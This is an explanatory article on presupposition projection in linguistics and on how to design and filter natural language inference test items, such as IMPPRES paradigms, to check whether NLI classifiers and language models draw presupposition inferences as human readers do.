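# Testing whether natural language inference models draw presupposition inferences as human readers do

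## Presupposition, projection and the inference task

A presupposition is content that a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. Philosophers have discussed the idea since Gottlob Frege in the 1890s, and linguists began studying it in earnest around 1970. Researchers now use presuppositions to test how well computer models understand text, usually through natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

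Someone who reads "Theo stopped smoking" concludes that Theo used to smoke and does not smoke now. Someone who reads "Theo didn't stop smoking" still concludes that he used to smoke, but not that he has quit; if anything, they conclude that he still smokes. A model that treats "stop" as people do should infer from both sentences that Theo used to smoke, but only from the first that he has quit.

### What survives negation

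In the strict sense used in formal semantics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible circumstance in which A is true. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", but "Bill didn't murder John" does not, since Bill could have killed him by accident. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, contrast this pair with "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right", which both commit the writer to Bush's having been right. "Kerry didn't show that Bush was right" has the same grammatical structure but does not commit the writer to this.

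The inference depends on a particular word or construction, which linguists call a trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many kinds, including "know", "stop" and "continue", definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago", and sentences of the form "It was X who did it".

A presupposition is said to project when it survives even though its trigger is under negation, in a question, in an if-clause or under a word like "maybe". "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies that there is a knave and that the knave did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still imply that there is a knave, but not that the knave did something illegal. Negation is the most convenient of these environments, but an inference that survives it is not necessarily a presupposition.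 "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

Presuppositions can also fail to project. A speaker can say "Theo didn't stop smoking: he never smoked in his life", and the listener drops the idea that Theo once smoked. This is called cancellation, and it normally works only when the trigger is embedded. "Theo stopped smoking, but he never smoked" sounds wrong. Implicatures, which a speaker suggests without strictly committing to them, can be cancelled even without embedding. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left some, but the speaker can add that he stole them all. The linguist Gerald Gazdar concluded from this pattern that a sentence whose trigger is not embedded usually entails the presupposition. A test of models therefore needs the negated sentence to distinguish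 a presupposition from an ordinary entailment, since both usually follow from the plain sentence. Even under negation, context cancels the presuppositions of soft triggers more readily than those of hard triggers.

### Two definitions

On the older, semantic definition, a sentence S presupposes p if p is true whenever S is true and whenever not-S is true. For example, "Theo stopped smoking" presupposes that Theo used to smoke. If he never smoked, neither "Theo stopped smoking" nor "Theo didn't stop smoking" can be true. In the philosopher P. F. Strawson's version, p must be true for S to be true or false at all. The two versions are equivalent as long as negation swaps true and false, and the negation of a sentence with no truth value also has none.

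Cancellation is a problem for the semantic definition of presupposition. "Theo didn't stop smoking; he never smoked" seems true of a lifelong non-smoker. Defenders of the semantic view usually answer that "not" has a second meaning, which turns a sentence without a truth value into a true one. This saves the definition but requires treating one of the most common words in English as ambiguous.

Stalnaker (1973), in *Presuppositions*, instead treated presupposition as first an attitude of speakers. A speaker presupposes p when disposed to talk as if p were true and as if the audience recognised that the speaker was taking it for granted. A sentence presupposes p only in a derived sense, when using it would normally be inappropriate unless the speaker presupposed p. One reason may be that the sentence would lack a truth value if p were false, but there are others. The word "even", for instance,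 arguably adds nothing to what a speaker asserts, only a background assumption that the case is surprising. The speaker's attitude is hard to define, and Stalnaker concedes in a later paper, *Common Ground*, having been "vague and equivocal" about exactly what it is.

The definitions give the same answer for "Theo didn't stop smoking", said with no prior context. They differ on sentences such as "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from an American general. The general added that he could not say whether Omar was dead, either. If "know" semantically presupposes its complement, the quoted sentence should require that Omar is alive, but nobody hears it that way. On Stalnaker's account, the listener reasons that a speaker who took Omar's survival for granted could not sincerely deny knowing of it. The expected inference therefore depends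 on both the verb and what the speaker can plausibly be taking for granted.

Speakers also presuppose things their listeners have never heard. In one of Stalnaker's examples, someone remarks that the new secretary is attractive, and another person replies that her husband thinks so too. The second speaker treats the marriage as common knowledge, and the first learns of it from the reply. Accepting a new presupposition as true in this way is called accommodation.

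When a trigger is embedded, readers have some choice about where to put the accommodated information. The usual reading of "Theo didn't stop smoking" puts it outside the negation, so the sentence means that Theo used to smoke and did not stop. The alternative puts it inside, so the sentence denies only that Theo used to smoke and then gave up, and is true even if he never smoked. Theorists widely agree that readers prefer the outside reading, and some studies of processing speed support this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody really knows why readers prefer it.

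### The inference task and its standard

An NLI item consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise.

"Follows" has a weaker meaning in this task than in logic. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) gives the working definition for an early competition in which the only answers were true and false. A text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...". One of the texts describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993 counts as true, although he could conceivably have died of his wounds in 1994. NIST's guidelines for a later round, *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), kept the same definition.

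Ordinary annotators applied a standard of this kind to build the large datasets that followed. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs. Annotators read a line of text and used it and their knowledge of the world to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four more people labelled each development and test pair, and the majority label among the five became the official one.

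*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this approach "entailment by democracy" and argues that it is a reasonable way to study how people use language but provides no basis for ruling that an inference is correct. That objection is fair if the goal is to test logic. For presupposition, the looser standard is closer to an advantage, because strict logic has no settled answer to whether "Theo didn't stop smoking" guarantees that he ever smoked, while a typical reader has little doubt. The looser standard also allows the inference from "Theo stopped smoking" to the conclusion that he does not smoke now, which most readers will draw even though he may have relapsed since.

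Zaenen and colleagues gave a practical argument for counting a presupposition as "entailment" even when the premise never asserts it and the reader did not already know it. They argued that the writer is committed to presupposed material, which is often news to the reader, so a system that answers questions from text should use it just as it uses assertions. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tied the point to the format of the task. A premise has no preceding conversation, so anything it presupposes beyond general knowledge is new, and the model has to accommodate it to give the label entailment. Some datasets made this a rule, such as *WANLI* (2022), whose annotator guidelines state that a question used as a premise entails its presuppositions. Labels collected under such a rule partly reflect the instruction, so they are weaker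 evidence of what readers would infer unprompted.

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label lumps together unrelated sentences, hypotheses more specific than the premise, and inferences that something in the context has blocked. If a model answers "neutral" to the pair "Theo didn't stop smoking" and "Theo used to smoke", it may have treated the presupposition as cancelled or missed the connection between stopping and having smoked, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

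### How a model produces a label

An NLI classifier is a model that has learned the task from labelled pairs. In the version of BERT that Jeretič and colleagues tested, the premise and hypothesis are entered as one sequence with a special marker at the front. The network computes a list of numbers for that marker, a final layer turns them into scores for the three labels, and the model picks the label with the highest score. Classifiers do well on ordinary items, and *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) reports accuracies between 91 and 93 percent for four compact ones. But ordinary items seldom depend on presupposition. When three experts in semantics went through 200 MultiNLI pairs for Jeretič and colleagues, at least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only 8. A classifier trained on such data has seen few examples of presupposition, so any success on presupposition items most likely comes from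 the general text that the network was trained on before the labelled pairs.

A prompted language model has not been trained specifically on the task and is instructed in words instead. A typical prompt, printed in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), tells the model that it is an expert in natural language inference and asks it to choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. The tester can then read the label from the model's written answer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) instead offered the labels as lettered choices and took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability. Their models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did poorly on most NLI datasets with no worked example in the prompt and much better with one. A low score from such a model can therefore reflect trouble with the question's format.

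### The logic of the negation test

The smallest useful test crosses two premises with two hypotheses.

| Premise | Presupposed: "Theo used to smoke" | Merely entailed: "Theo does not smoke now" |
|---|---|---|
| "Theo stopped smoking" | entailment | entailment |
| "Theo didn't stop smoking" | entailment | contradiction |

Neither a single cell of the table nor the average over all four shows much about whether a model handles projection. A model that ignores "didn't" predicts entailment everywhere and gets three of the four cells right. A model that predicts contradiction whenever the premise is negative also gets three right, missing only the presupposition. Jeretič and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer on an embedded trigger as evidence of projection only if the model also passed two other items built from the same words. One tested whether it identified the presupposition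 of the plain sentence, and the other tested whether it correctly handled the effect of negation on an ordinary entailment.

The contradiction in the bottom row depends on the presupposition. If Theo never smoked, "Theo didn't stop smoking" can be true in the cancelled sense even though he does not smoke now, so a reader who allows for that possibility should answer neutral to both hypotheses. A safer control uses the whole plain sentence as the hypothesis, because "Theo didn't stop smoking" contradicts "Theo stopped smoking" on any reading. Jeretič and colleagues built their negation controls this way. When negation removes an entailment, the right label is sometimes neutral rather than contradiction, as with "Bill didn't murder John" and "Bill killed John".

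### Matching theory and matching readers

The labels in the table come from linguistic theory, according to which "stop" presupposes an earlier habit and that presupposition survives negation. A model that reproduces these labels may still differ from readers in when it draws the inference, and only human judgments can show whether it does. Comparing the model with the labels and comparing it with readers probably give the same result for Theo, but they should differ for the general's remark about Mullah Omar. A model that answers "neutral" to the hypothesis that Omar is alive breaks the rule that "know" presupposes its complement, but it agrees with readers.

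Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, compared models' ratings with human ratings and assessed the models' reasoning on the same items, using if-sentences and possessives instead of negation. They asked 120 people and four language models to rate, from 0 to 7, how likely a presupposition was to be true. For example, "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" presupposes that Jack has a wetsuit. A separate model then checked each model's written reasoning against criteria drawn from linguistic theory. When the items came with a line of background, the ratings from the small model Qwen2.5-7B matched the human ranking of the items best, with a correlation of 0.38, but its reasoning met the fewest criteria, 39 percent. GPT-5 met the most, 63 percent, but its ratings showed no significant correlation with the human ones. It gave a 6 to the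 presupposition that the diver has a wetsuit, and also to the presupposition that a woman described only as liking coffee has one.

The split is less clear than it looks from those figures. A correlation of 0.38 is modest, and the two models' average distances from the human ratings were nearly equal, at 1.32 points for Qwen and 1.34 for GPT-5. The checklist also graded explanations, and Azin and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model may just be better at writing them. Still, GPT-5's two identical ratings show that the standards can give different results on a single item. Its explanation cited the possessive, which is the trigger, while the human raters also considered whether the person in the sentence was likely to own a wetsuit.

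## Choosing trigger verbs and writing out what they presuppose

"Theo stopped smoking" makes an easy test item because anyone can say what "stop" presupposes, but most verbs need more care. The item writer has to choose a verb, state its presupposition in a sentence that can serve as the hypothesis, and negate the premise without spoiling it. A mistake at any step gives the pair the wrong label, so a model that interprets the pair correctly loses a point.

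### Three verb classes

Change-of-state, aspectual and clause-embedding verbs suit the negation test because the presuppositions of each class follow a simple schema.

| Class | Schema | Plain premise | Negated premise | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-of-state | X was in a different state just before | "Cats appeared on the street" | "Cats didn't appear on the street" | Cats had not been on the street right before then |
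| Aspectual | X was ("stop", "continue") or was not ("begin") doing it before | "Lisa stopped petting the cat" | "Lisa didn't stop petting the cat" | Lisa had been petting the cat |
| Clause-embedding | The complement is true | "Jane knows that it's raining" | "Jane doesn't know that it's raining" | It's raining |

*NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021), a corpus of real English sentences with triggers, was built using a list of 43 change-of-state verbs, from "appear" and "arrive" to "wake" and "win". The list also contains "remain" and "stay", which do not fit the schema, since a door that remained shut was shut before. Writing a schema for each verb is safer than relying on its class. The usual mistake with these verbs is getting the time wrong. In one pair from the dataset of Jeretič and colleagues, the hypothesis "Gary is unemployed" is supposed to follow from the premise "Gary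 did get a job". Being unemployed is the earlier state, so the present tense makes the hypothesis false. Even "Gary was unemployed" would be doubtful, because people with jobs also get new ones.

Linguists often treat aspectual verbs as change-of-state verbs. Parrish and colleagues separated them by grammar, because an aspectual verb takes a verb phrase without tense, such as "petting Tom's cat" or "to eat the kibble". The usual mistake in writing out what an aspectual verb presupposes is to leave out the time. From "At the age of 55, I began preparing myself to die", they derived the hypothesis "Before age 55, I was not yet preparing to die". Without "Before age 55", the hypothesis could be about the present, when the speaker may well be preparing.

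With a clause-embedding verb, a writer may mistake another entailment for the presupposition. "Jane knows that it's raining" entails both that it is raining and that Jane believes it is, but "Jane doesn't know that it's raining" still implies only that it is raining. Copying the verb's complement can also leave a pronoun without a referent. "In 20 years we'll realize that's a mistake" gives "That's a mistake", which nobody can judge out of context, so Parrish and colleagues replaced "that" with its referent, "pushing people towards pharmaceuticals". They also included verbs such as "think" and "say", which do not normally presuppose their complements, because linguists disagree about whether factive verbs form a distinct class.

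### Soft and hard triggers

The standard way to tell soft triggers from hard ones is to make it obvious that the speaker does not know whether the presupposition is true. *The presuppositions of soft triggers are obligatory scalar implicatures* (Romoli) applies this test to "win" and to clefts, sentences of the form "It was X who did it". A speaker can say "I don't know whether Bill entered the marathon, but if he won, he'll be celebrating", so "win" is a soft trigger. It is odd to say "I don't know whether anybody broke the computer, but if it's Mary who broke it, she should repair it", so the cleft is a hard trigger.

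The test works under negation as well. Simons's *On the Conversational Basis of Some Presuppositions* gives the example "I have no idea whether Jane ever smoked, but she hasn't stopped smoking", said by someone who has noticed that Jane lacks a symptom people show when they quit. "Again" behaves differently. If a slight acquaintance in a video shop asks "Are you renting *Manhattan* again?", the customer has to conclude that he thinks she has rented it before, even if he is unlikely to know.

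Soft and hard triggers also differ when the subject is a phrase like "some of these students". According to Romoli, "Some of these students stopped smoking" does not imply that all of the students used to smoke, but "Some of these students also smoke Marlboros" implies that they all smoke something else. With "none of these students", both kinds of trigger give an inference about every student. Using a single named subject avoids this complication.

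Abrusán (2016), in *Presupposition cancellation*, argues against the division between soft and hard triggers and explains the differences by how each trigger interacts with context, for example with emphasis. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, object that nobody has turned "easy to cancel" into a clear criterion, and that verbs of the same class differ. "Stop" and "continue" both presuppose an earlier activity, but they say the presupposition of "continue" is much harder to cancel because the verb needs a specific earlier period that the listener can identify. Gyarmathy, in *Culminations and presuppositions*, calls "win" an "extra soft" trigger, because context can cancel its presupposition even when the verb isn't embedded. If that is right, "win" is a poor choice for a test that treats the inference from the plain premise as certain. It also makes sense to report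 results verb by verb, since an average over soft triggers would hide such differences.

Hard triggers are a useful check on the human raters. Parrish and colleagues included clefts and "both" because they expected people to accept their presuppositions nearly every time. The context may justify a rater's hesitation over a soft trigger, but if a rater doubts that "It isn't the horse racing that is just for children" implies that something is just for children, the more likely causes are inattention, unclear instructions or a badly worded hypothesis.

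Bad wording did distort some ratings. Raters thought it very improbable that "there are exactly two men", although the premise said that both men talked, presumably because the world contains many more. Changing the premise to "both men in the room" and the hypothesis to match solved the problem. Clefts need similar care, because "It was my cat that made a noise" suggests both that something made a noise and that nothing else did. In *PROPRES*, Asami and Sugawara (2023) collected human labels for part of the dataset of Jeretič and colleagues and found that people gave the expected answer on the second inference only 74.1 percent of the time, even without negation. Only the inference that something made a noise is reliable enough for a check.

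### Why soft triggers give way

Linguists have proposed several explanations of why context cancels soft presuppositions so easily. These explanations matter to an item writer because they differ on when a reader should not infer the presupposition.

Dorit Abusch's explanation starts from contrasting words. "Win" brings "lose" to mind, "stop" brings "continue", and "know" brings "be unaware". Listeners normally assume that one of the two applies. If Bill either won or lost, he took part. Someone who hears "Theo didn't stop smoking" assumes that Theo either stopped or continued, so he must have smoked. Because this is only an assumption about the conversation, listeners can give it up when the context gives them reason to doubt it.

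Romoli objects that the explanation is too weak when one trigger sits inside another. "John didn't stop winning" implies that John used to win, but the contrasting words yield four possibilities: he stopped winning, stopped losing, continued winning or continued losing. These have in common only that he used to compete. Roberts and Simons question the choice of contrasts. After "Melinda doesn't *know* that her promotion has been approved", a natural continuation is "she just thinks it has". If "think" is one of the alternatives to "know", the set no longer implies that the promotion was approved.

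Romoli's own account treats soft presuppositions like the inference from "Not every student came" to "Some students came". A speaker who believed that no students came could have made that stronger statement, so the listener concludes that it is false. "Stop smoking" has a weaker alternative, "used to smoke", just as "every" has "some". Because "Mary stopped smoking" entails "Mary used to smoke", "Mary didn't use to smoke" entails "Mary didn't stop smoking" and is the stronger of the two negated sentences. When a speaker says only that Mary didn't stop smoking, the listener takes the stronger sentence to be false and concludes that she used to smoke and didn't stop. Without negation, "Mary stopped smoking" already entails that she used to smoke, so the listener doesn't need this extra inference.

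On this view, the inference from the plain sentence is an entailment and the inference from the negated one is an implicature. Listeners drop the implicature when it would conflict with the speaker's admitted ignorance. People draw soft presuppositions more reliably than ordinary implicatures, especially from if-clauses, and Romoli accounts for this by treating the implicature of a soft trigger as obligatory. Romoli acknowledges that the account does not explain where the weaker partners come from.

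Following a suggestion of Stalnaker's, Simons instead asks why a speaker would raise the question that a sentence answers. "Jane didn't stop laughing" answers the question of whether she stopped, and there is little reason to ask that unless she had been laughing. The inference remains if "stop" is replaced with "quit", "cease" or "discontinue", which suggests that it comes from the content rather than from a particular word. But "Jane stopped laughing" entails both that she was laughing before and that she was not laughing afterwards, and this reasoning alone does not determine which of the two should survive negation. Simons's tentative answer is that laughing before is a precondition of stopping, while not laughing afterwards is a result.

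Roberts and Simons developed that answer into a fuller account, in which readers look for a background that makes the remark worth making. "Jane doesn't know that it's raining" is true whenever the weather is dry, so it is barely informative if it might not be raining. If it is raining, the sentence gives readers information about Jane. On this account, readers should not infer the precondition when the speaker evidently doesn't know whether it holds, when it is in dispute, or when it is the very thing under discussion. For example, if someone asks whether there is a decision on Jane's tenure and a close colleague replies that Jane isn't aware that there's been one, the colleague is not taking a decision for granted.

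Abrusán, in *Focus, Evidentiality and Soft triggers*, proposes that a sentence presupposes any entailment that is not about the time of its main verb. A sentence is about a time if changing only the facts at that time could change whether the sentence is true. "John knows that it was raining" entails that John has a belief now and that it rained earlier, so it presupposes the rain. In "John knows that it is raining", the two times coincide, but Abrusán disregards this overlap as accidental. Roberts and Simons reply that such overlap is not always accidental. Anyone who is winning a race must be in it at that moment, yet "Jane isn't winning" still implies that she is taking part.

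According to Abrusán, a presupposition is cancelled when the verb's complement becomes a second main point of the sentence. If someone asks why Louise no longer comes to meetings and hears "Henry discovered that she's left town", the news is that she has left, and Henry is only the source, so the sentence doesn't presuppose that she has left. Stress can have the same effect. Abrusán holds that some feature of the sentence has to mark the shift and that changing the topic of conversation is not enough, whereas Roberts and Simons hold that the topic alone can be enough.

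All four accounts predict the same answer for "Theo didn't stop smoking" on its own, so a plain negated item cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ when the item includes a line of context or an emphasised word. A writer should leave both out when testing projection and add them when testing cancellation. Even then, two raters may stress the same sentence differently in their heads, because written text does not show stress.

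### Wording the hypothesis

For a change-of-state verb, the hypothesis has to describe a state the premise never mentions. The premise "Images from his exterior sensors snapped into focus" gives the hypothesis "Previously, images from his exterior sensors hadn't been in focus", and "Bill dropped the vase" gives "Bill had been holding the vase just before then". No mechanical rule turns "drop" into "hold", and Parrish and colleagues concede that some of the neutral labels for change-of-state verbs may therefore reflect the wording of the hypothesis rather than real doubt about the presupposition.

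Roberts and Simons offer two tests that can catch a bad wording, although they designed them to support their theory. One is to ask whether the state in the hypothesis is part of what allowed for the event. Being on a ladder is part of what allowed for Jane's fall from it, but being off the ladder is not. The other test is counterfactual, and the tester asks whether the event could have happened without that state. Jane could not have fallen from a ladder she was never on. For verbs that describe a lasting state, such as "know", the tester has to use "come to know" instead. Knowing something includes believing it, so with "know" the belief would pass the test as well as the fact.

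The counterfactual explains why "hide" is a difficult trigger. One pair that Asami and Sugawara examined has the premise "Omar is hiding Ben" and the hypothesis "Ben was out in the open". Omar could still have hidden Ben if Ben had not been out in the open, for instance by moving him from one cupboard to another. People gave the expected label for the change-of-state pairs only 66.3 percent of the time, even without negation, and Asami and Sugawara left the whole class out of their analysis of embedded triggers. "Burst into tears" is similarly difficult, since raters accepted that "Brother S burst into tears" implies that he wasn't crying before, but mostly chose neutral when the premise was negated. Parrish and colleagues suggest that a person can cry softly and then burst into tears, which would make the presupposition weak.

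For a clause-embedding verb such as "know" or "realize", the writer can usually copy the complement as the hypothesis, which leaves little room for error. But every word of the hypothesis then appears in the premise, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will get the item right regardless of how it handles the verb. To detect this, Parrish and colleagues took 200 items, 20 for each of their ten trigger types, and changed each hypothesis slightly so that it no longer followed. For example, "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group" implies that there are two sides of town, and the altered hypothesis was that there are three.

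Whatever the verb, the hypothesis must not assume that the event took place. Parrish and colleagues encountered this problem with "manage", which presupposes difficulty. "They didn't manage to make it to shore" implies that reaching the shore *would take* effort, not that it *took* effort, because they never reached it. Similarly, "Jane had been laughing before she stopped" is a bad hypothesis for "Jane didn't stop laughing" because it assumes that she stopped.

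### Negating the premise

Adding "not" to a sentence can introduce an ambiguity the writer did not intend. "The man did not shed tears again" can mean that he had cried before but did not cry this time, or that he had not cried on an earlier occasion and did not cry this time either. Only the first reading presupposes earlier tears, so a model that chooses the second has made no mistake about presupposition. Asami and Sugawara suspect that this ambiguity lowered the measured rate of projection for "again".

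Negation can apply to other phrases in the same way. Simons notes that "George isn't arriving on Wednesday" suggests that he is arriving on another day, and "The baby didn't cry loudly" suggests that the baby cried. The sentence about turning 55 has this weakness, because "At the age of 55, I didn't begin preparing myself to die" may mean that the speaker began at 50, which would make the hypothesis about the years before 55 false.

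Negation can also make a sentence incoherent. "The dog started digging and uncovered the bone" becomes "The dog didn't start digging and uncovered the bone", which doesn't explain how the dog uncovered the bone. The writer can cut the second half or discard the sentence. Small words cause less obvious problems. "I know what Elissa's hobby is already" is fine, but "I don't know what Elissa's hobby is already" sounds much less natural. Parrish and colleagues removed "already" here, and removed "even", "so" and "also" where they clashed with negation. If the original was negative and contained "yet", they removed it from the positive version. They edited 12.9 percent of their examples in some way. The writer has to make any such change in both premises, or the plain and negated versions will differ in more than the negation.

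Implausible content can weaken the inference even in a grammatical sentence. In an example from Asami and Sugawara, "John didn't stop going to the restaurant" suggests that he used to go there. Readers are less likely to conclude from "John didn't stop going to the moon" that he used to go to the moon.

### Three items from start to finish

Suppose the raw sentence for a change-of-state verb is "The cellar door had already opened and let out a cat". Its negation, "The cellar door hadn't already opened and let out a cat", is clumsy and doesn't make clear which half is false. Removing "already" and the cat leaves "The cellar door had opened". "The cellar door was locked" fails as a hypothesis because an unlocked door can open too, but "The cellar door was closed just before then" passes the counterfactual test. "Open" is also a better choice than "melt" with ice as its subject, because a reader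 knows that ice is solid whatever the verb.

The aspectual verb "begin" appears in "At 40 he even began taking piano lessons", where an earlier sentence identifies the man as Marek. The premise becomes "Marek began taking piano lessons", with "at 40" removed for the same reason as the age of 55. A suitable hypothesis is "Just before then, Marek was not taking piano lessons". "Until then, Marek had not taken piano lessons" is worse for two reasons. It suggests that he took lessons afterwards, which conflicts with the negated premise, and it rules out lessons in childhood, although "begin" allows for them. The suitable hypothesis still contains "not", which some models treat as a sign of contradiction, so the set also needs verbs like "stop", whose hypotheses are affirmative.

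A writer could build a clause-embedding item from "By then Nora had realized that it was locked", where "it" is an office. Replacing "it" and dropping "by then" gives the premise "Nora had realized that the office was locked", and the writer can copy the complement, "the office was locked", as the hypothesis. Every word of the hypothesis then appears in the premise, so a model could predict the right label from word overlap alone. The item therefore needs a control with the premise "Nora didn't think that the office was locked", which has the same overlap but does not presuppose that the office was locked, and the expected label is neutral.

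| Plain premise | Negated premise | Hypothesis (entailed by both) |
|---|---|---|
| "The cellar door opened" | "The cellar door didn't open" | "The cellar door was closed just before then" |
| "Marek began taking piano lessons" | "Marek didn't begin taking piano lessons" | "Just before then, Marek was not taking piano lessons" |
| "Nora realized that the office was locked" | "Nora didn't realize that the office was locked" | "The office was locked" |

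### When to accept an item

An item is ready for raters and models if it meets these conditions:

- Both premises sound natural, and they differ only in the negation.
- The negation has one plausible target, with no "again", time phrase or second clause to compete for it.
- The hypothesis names a precondition of the event, at the right time, and could be true even if the event never happened.
- The hypothesis is believable, but a reader could not guess it without the trigger verb.
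- If the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise, a companion item repeats them just as closely and has a different label.
- A second person has checked the wording, as Parrish and colleagues required for every sentence.

An item should also be dropped if raters do not accept its hypothesis after the plain premise, because their answer to the negated version then can't show whether the presupposition projects.

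## Building controlled sentence pairs from templates

Writing thousands of test items by hand is too slow, so a tester can write a template once and have a program fill it with words. Jeretič and colleagues built their dataset, IMPPRES (short for "implicature and presupposition"), this way.

### From template to labelled pair

A template fixes the order of the parts of a sentence, such as a subject followed by a verb phrase, and leaves the words open. The program that Jeretič and colleagues used draws the words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Each item has grammatical labels, so the program can make a verb agree with its subject and give the verb the right kind of object. Sentences from one template can still differ in structure, because the program may add an object or a clause to a verb phrase, depending on the verb.

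The template also determines the label. If one template produces "The cat escaped" and a linked one produces "The cat used to be captive", the program labels the pair "entailment" without anyone judging it. The *Dataset Card for IMPPRES* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, lists both the sentences and the labels as machine-generated.

Jeretič and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 25,500 pairs in the preprint but 32,000 in the abstract of the conference version. The preprint's figure matches the released files. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists nine presupposition sets of 1,900 pairs each and seven implicature sets of 1,200 each, which add up to 25,500. About two thirds of the pairs test presupposition, and the rest test implicatures, such as the step from "some" to "not all".

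### Nineteen pairs from one sentence

Each presupposition set contains 100 paradigms, each a group of 19 sentence pairs built from one trigger sentence. The trigger sentence appears plain, negated, under a modal, as a question and in an if-clause. Each of these five versions is the premise for three hypotheses, which makes 15 target pairs. For the premise "Jo's cat yawned", the hypotheses are "Jo has a cat" (entailment), "Jo doesn't have a cat" (contradiction) and "Amy has a cat" (neutral). The other four pairs are controls, each with one of the four embedded versions as its premise and the plain trigger sentence as its hypothesis.

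The paper's example for change-of-state verbs is "The cat escaped", with the presupposition "The cat used to be captive". Applying the same pattern to it gives a paradigm that includes these nine pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat escaped" | "The cat used to be captive" | entailment | target |
| "The cat escaped" | "The cat didn't use to be captive" | contradiction | target |
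| "The cat escaped" | "The dog used to be captive" | neutral | target |
| "The cat didn't escape" | "The cat used to be captive" | entailment | target |
| "The cat didn't escape" | "The cat didn't use to be captive" | contradiction | target |
| "The cat didn't escape" | "The dog used to be captive" | neutral | target |
| "Did the cat escape?" | "The cat used to be captive" | entailment | target |
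| "The cat didn't escape" | "The cat escaped" | contradiction | control |
| "Did the cat escape?" | "The cat escaped" | neutral | control |

The other ten pairs complete the question version and add the premises "It's possible that the cat escaped" and "If the cat escaped, it's OK".

The example also shows a drawback of using one hypothesis for five premises. "Used to be captive" suggests that the captivity is over, which fits a cat that escaped better than one that didn't. "Theo used to smoke" has the same slight flaw when it is the hypothesis for "Theo didn't stop smoking". Someone writing the items by hand could choose "The cat was captive just before then", which suits all five premises.

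### The filter

A high score on the target pairs is weak evidence of projection. If the model that ignored "didn't" in the example about Theo also ignores "it's possible that", "if" and question marks, it treats all five premises as "The cat escaped". If it has also learned what "escape" presupposes, it labels all 15 target pairs correctly and misses only the four controls, so its accuracy on the whole paradigm is 15 out of 19, or 79 percent.

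The two extra checks that Jeretič and colleagues required act as a filter against such models. For negation, the procedure has three steps:

1. Look at the control, "The cat didn't escape" with "The cat escaped". If the model's label is anything other than contradiction, discard this paradigm's target pairs for negation.
2. Look at the plain pair, "The cat escaped" with "The cat used to be captive". If the label isn't entailment, discard them too, because a model that doesn't connect escaping with captivity has nothing to project.
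3. If the model passed both checks, look at "The cat didn't escape" with "The cat used to be captive". Entailment counts as projection, and any other label counts as a failure.

The tester repeats this for the question, the modal and the if-clause, each with its own control. The final score is the share of correct answers among the remaining pairs.

The table follows three imaginary models through these steps. None of them handles projection.

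| Pair | Correct label | Model that skips "didn't" | Model that labels every negated premise a contradiction | Model that ignores the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated premise, "The cat escaped" | contradiction | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| Plain premise, "The cat used to be captive" | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Negated premise, "The cat used to be captive" | entailment | entailment | contradiction | entailment |
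| Outcome | | discarded | counted as a failure | counted as projection |

The filter catches the model that skips "didn't", which would otherwise have passed. But it misses the model in the last column, which always labels "The cat used to be captive" as entailment and "The cat escaped" as contradiction, whatever the premise. Such a model is plausible because some kinds of hypothesis go with one label more often than others in the training data. The neutral pairs can expose it, because a model that ignores the premise has no basis for labeling "The cat used to be captive" as entailment and the same sentence about the dog as neutral.

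The filter also discards pairs instead of marking them wrong, so identical scores for two models may be based on very different numbers of pairs. A tester should report how many pairs were kept for each model.

Anyone who applies the filter to the released files first has to reassemble the paradigms using the "paradigmID" field. Hugging Face lists this field with a question mark instead of a description.

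### What the models of 2020 could do

Jeretič and colleagues tested three classifiers, all trained on MultiNLI. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which adds up one list of numbers per word and so loses word order. InferSent, a model from 2017, reads each sentence word by word in both directions. Only BERT-Large had its whole network trained on large amounts of ordinary text before the NLI training. On MultiNLI's development pairs, the bag-of-words model labelled 49.6 percent correctly, InferSent 67.6 percent and BERT 86.6 percent. The best system of the time reached 90.8 percent on the test pairs. All three models are now outdated, but their results show how the test works on models of very different ability.

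Only BERT did well on the controls. It labelled every negation control correctly and most of the controls for questions, modals and if-clauses. The other two models scored at or below chance, which is 33 percent with three labels.

On the plain premises, BERT's results depended heavily on the trigger:

| Trigger | Premise | Presupposition | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | "Only Lucille went to Spain" | "Lucille went to Spain" | always entailment |
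| Cleft, existence | "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica" | "Someone disliked Veronica" | always entailment |
| Possessive | "Bill's handyman won" | "Bill has a handyman" | always entailment |
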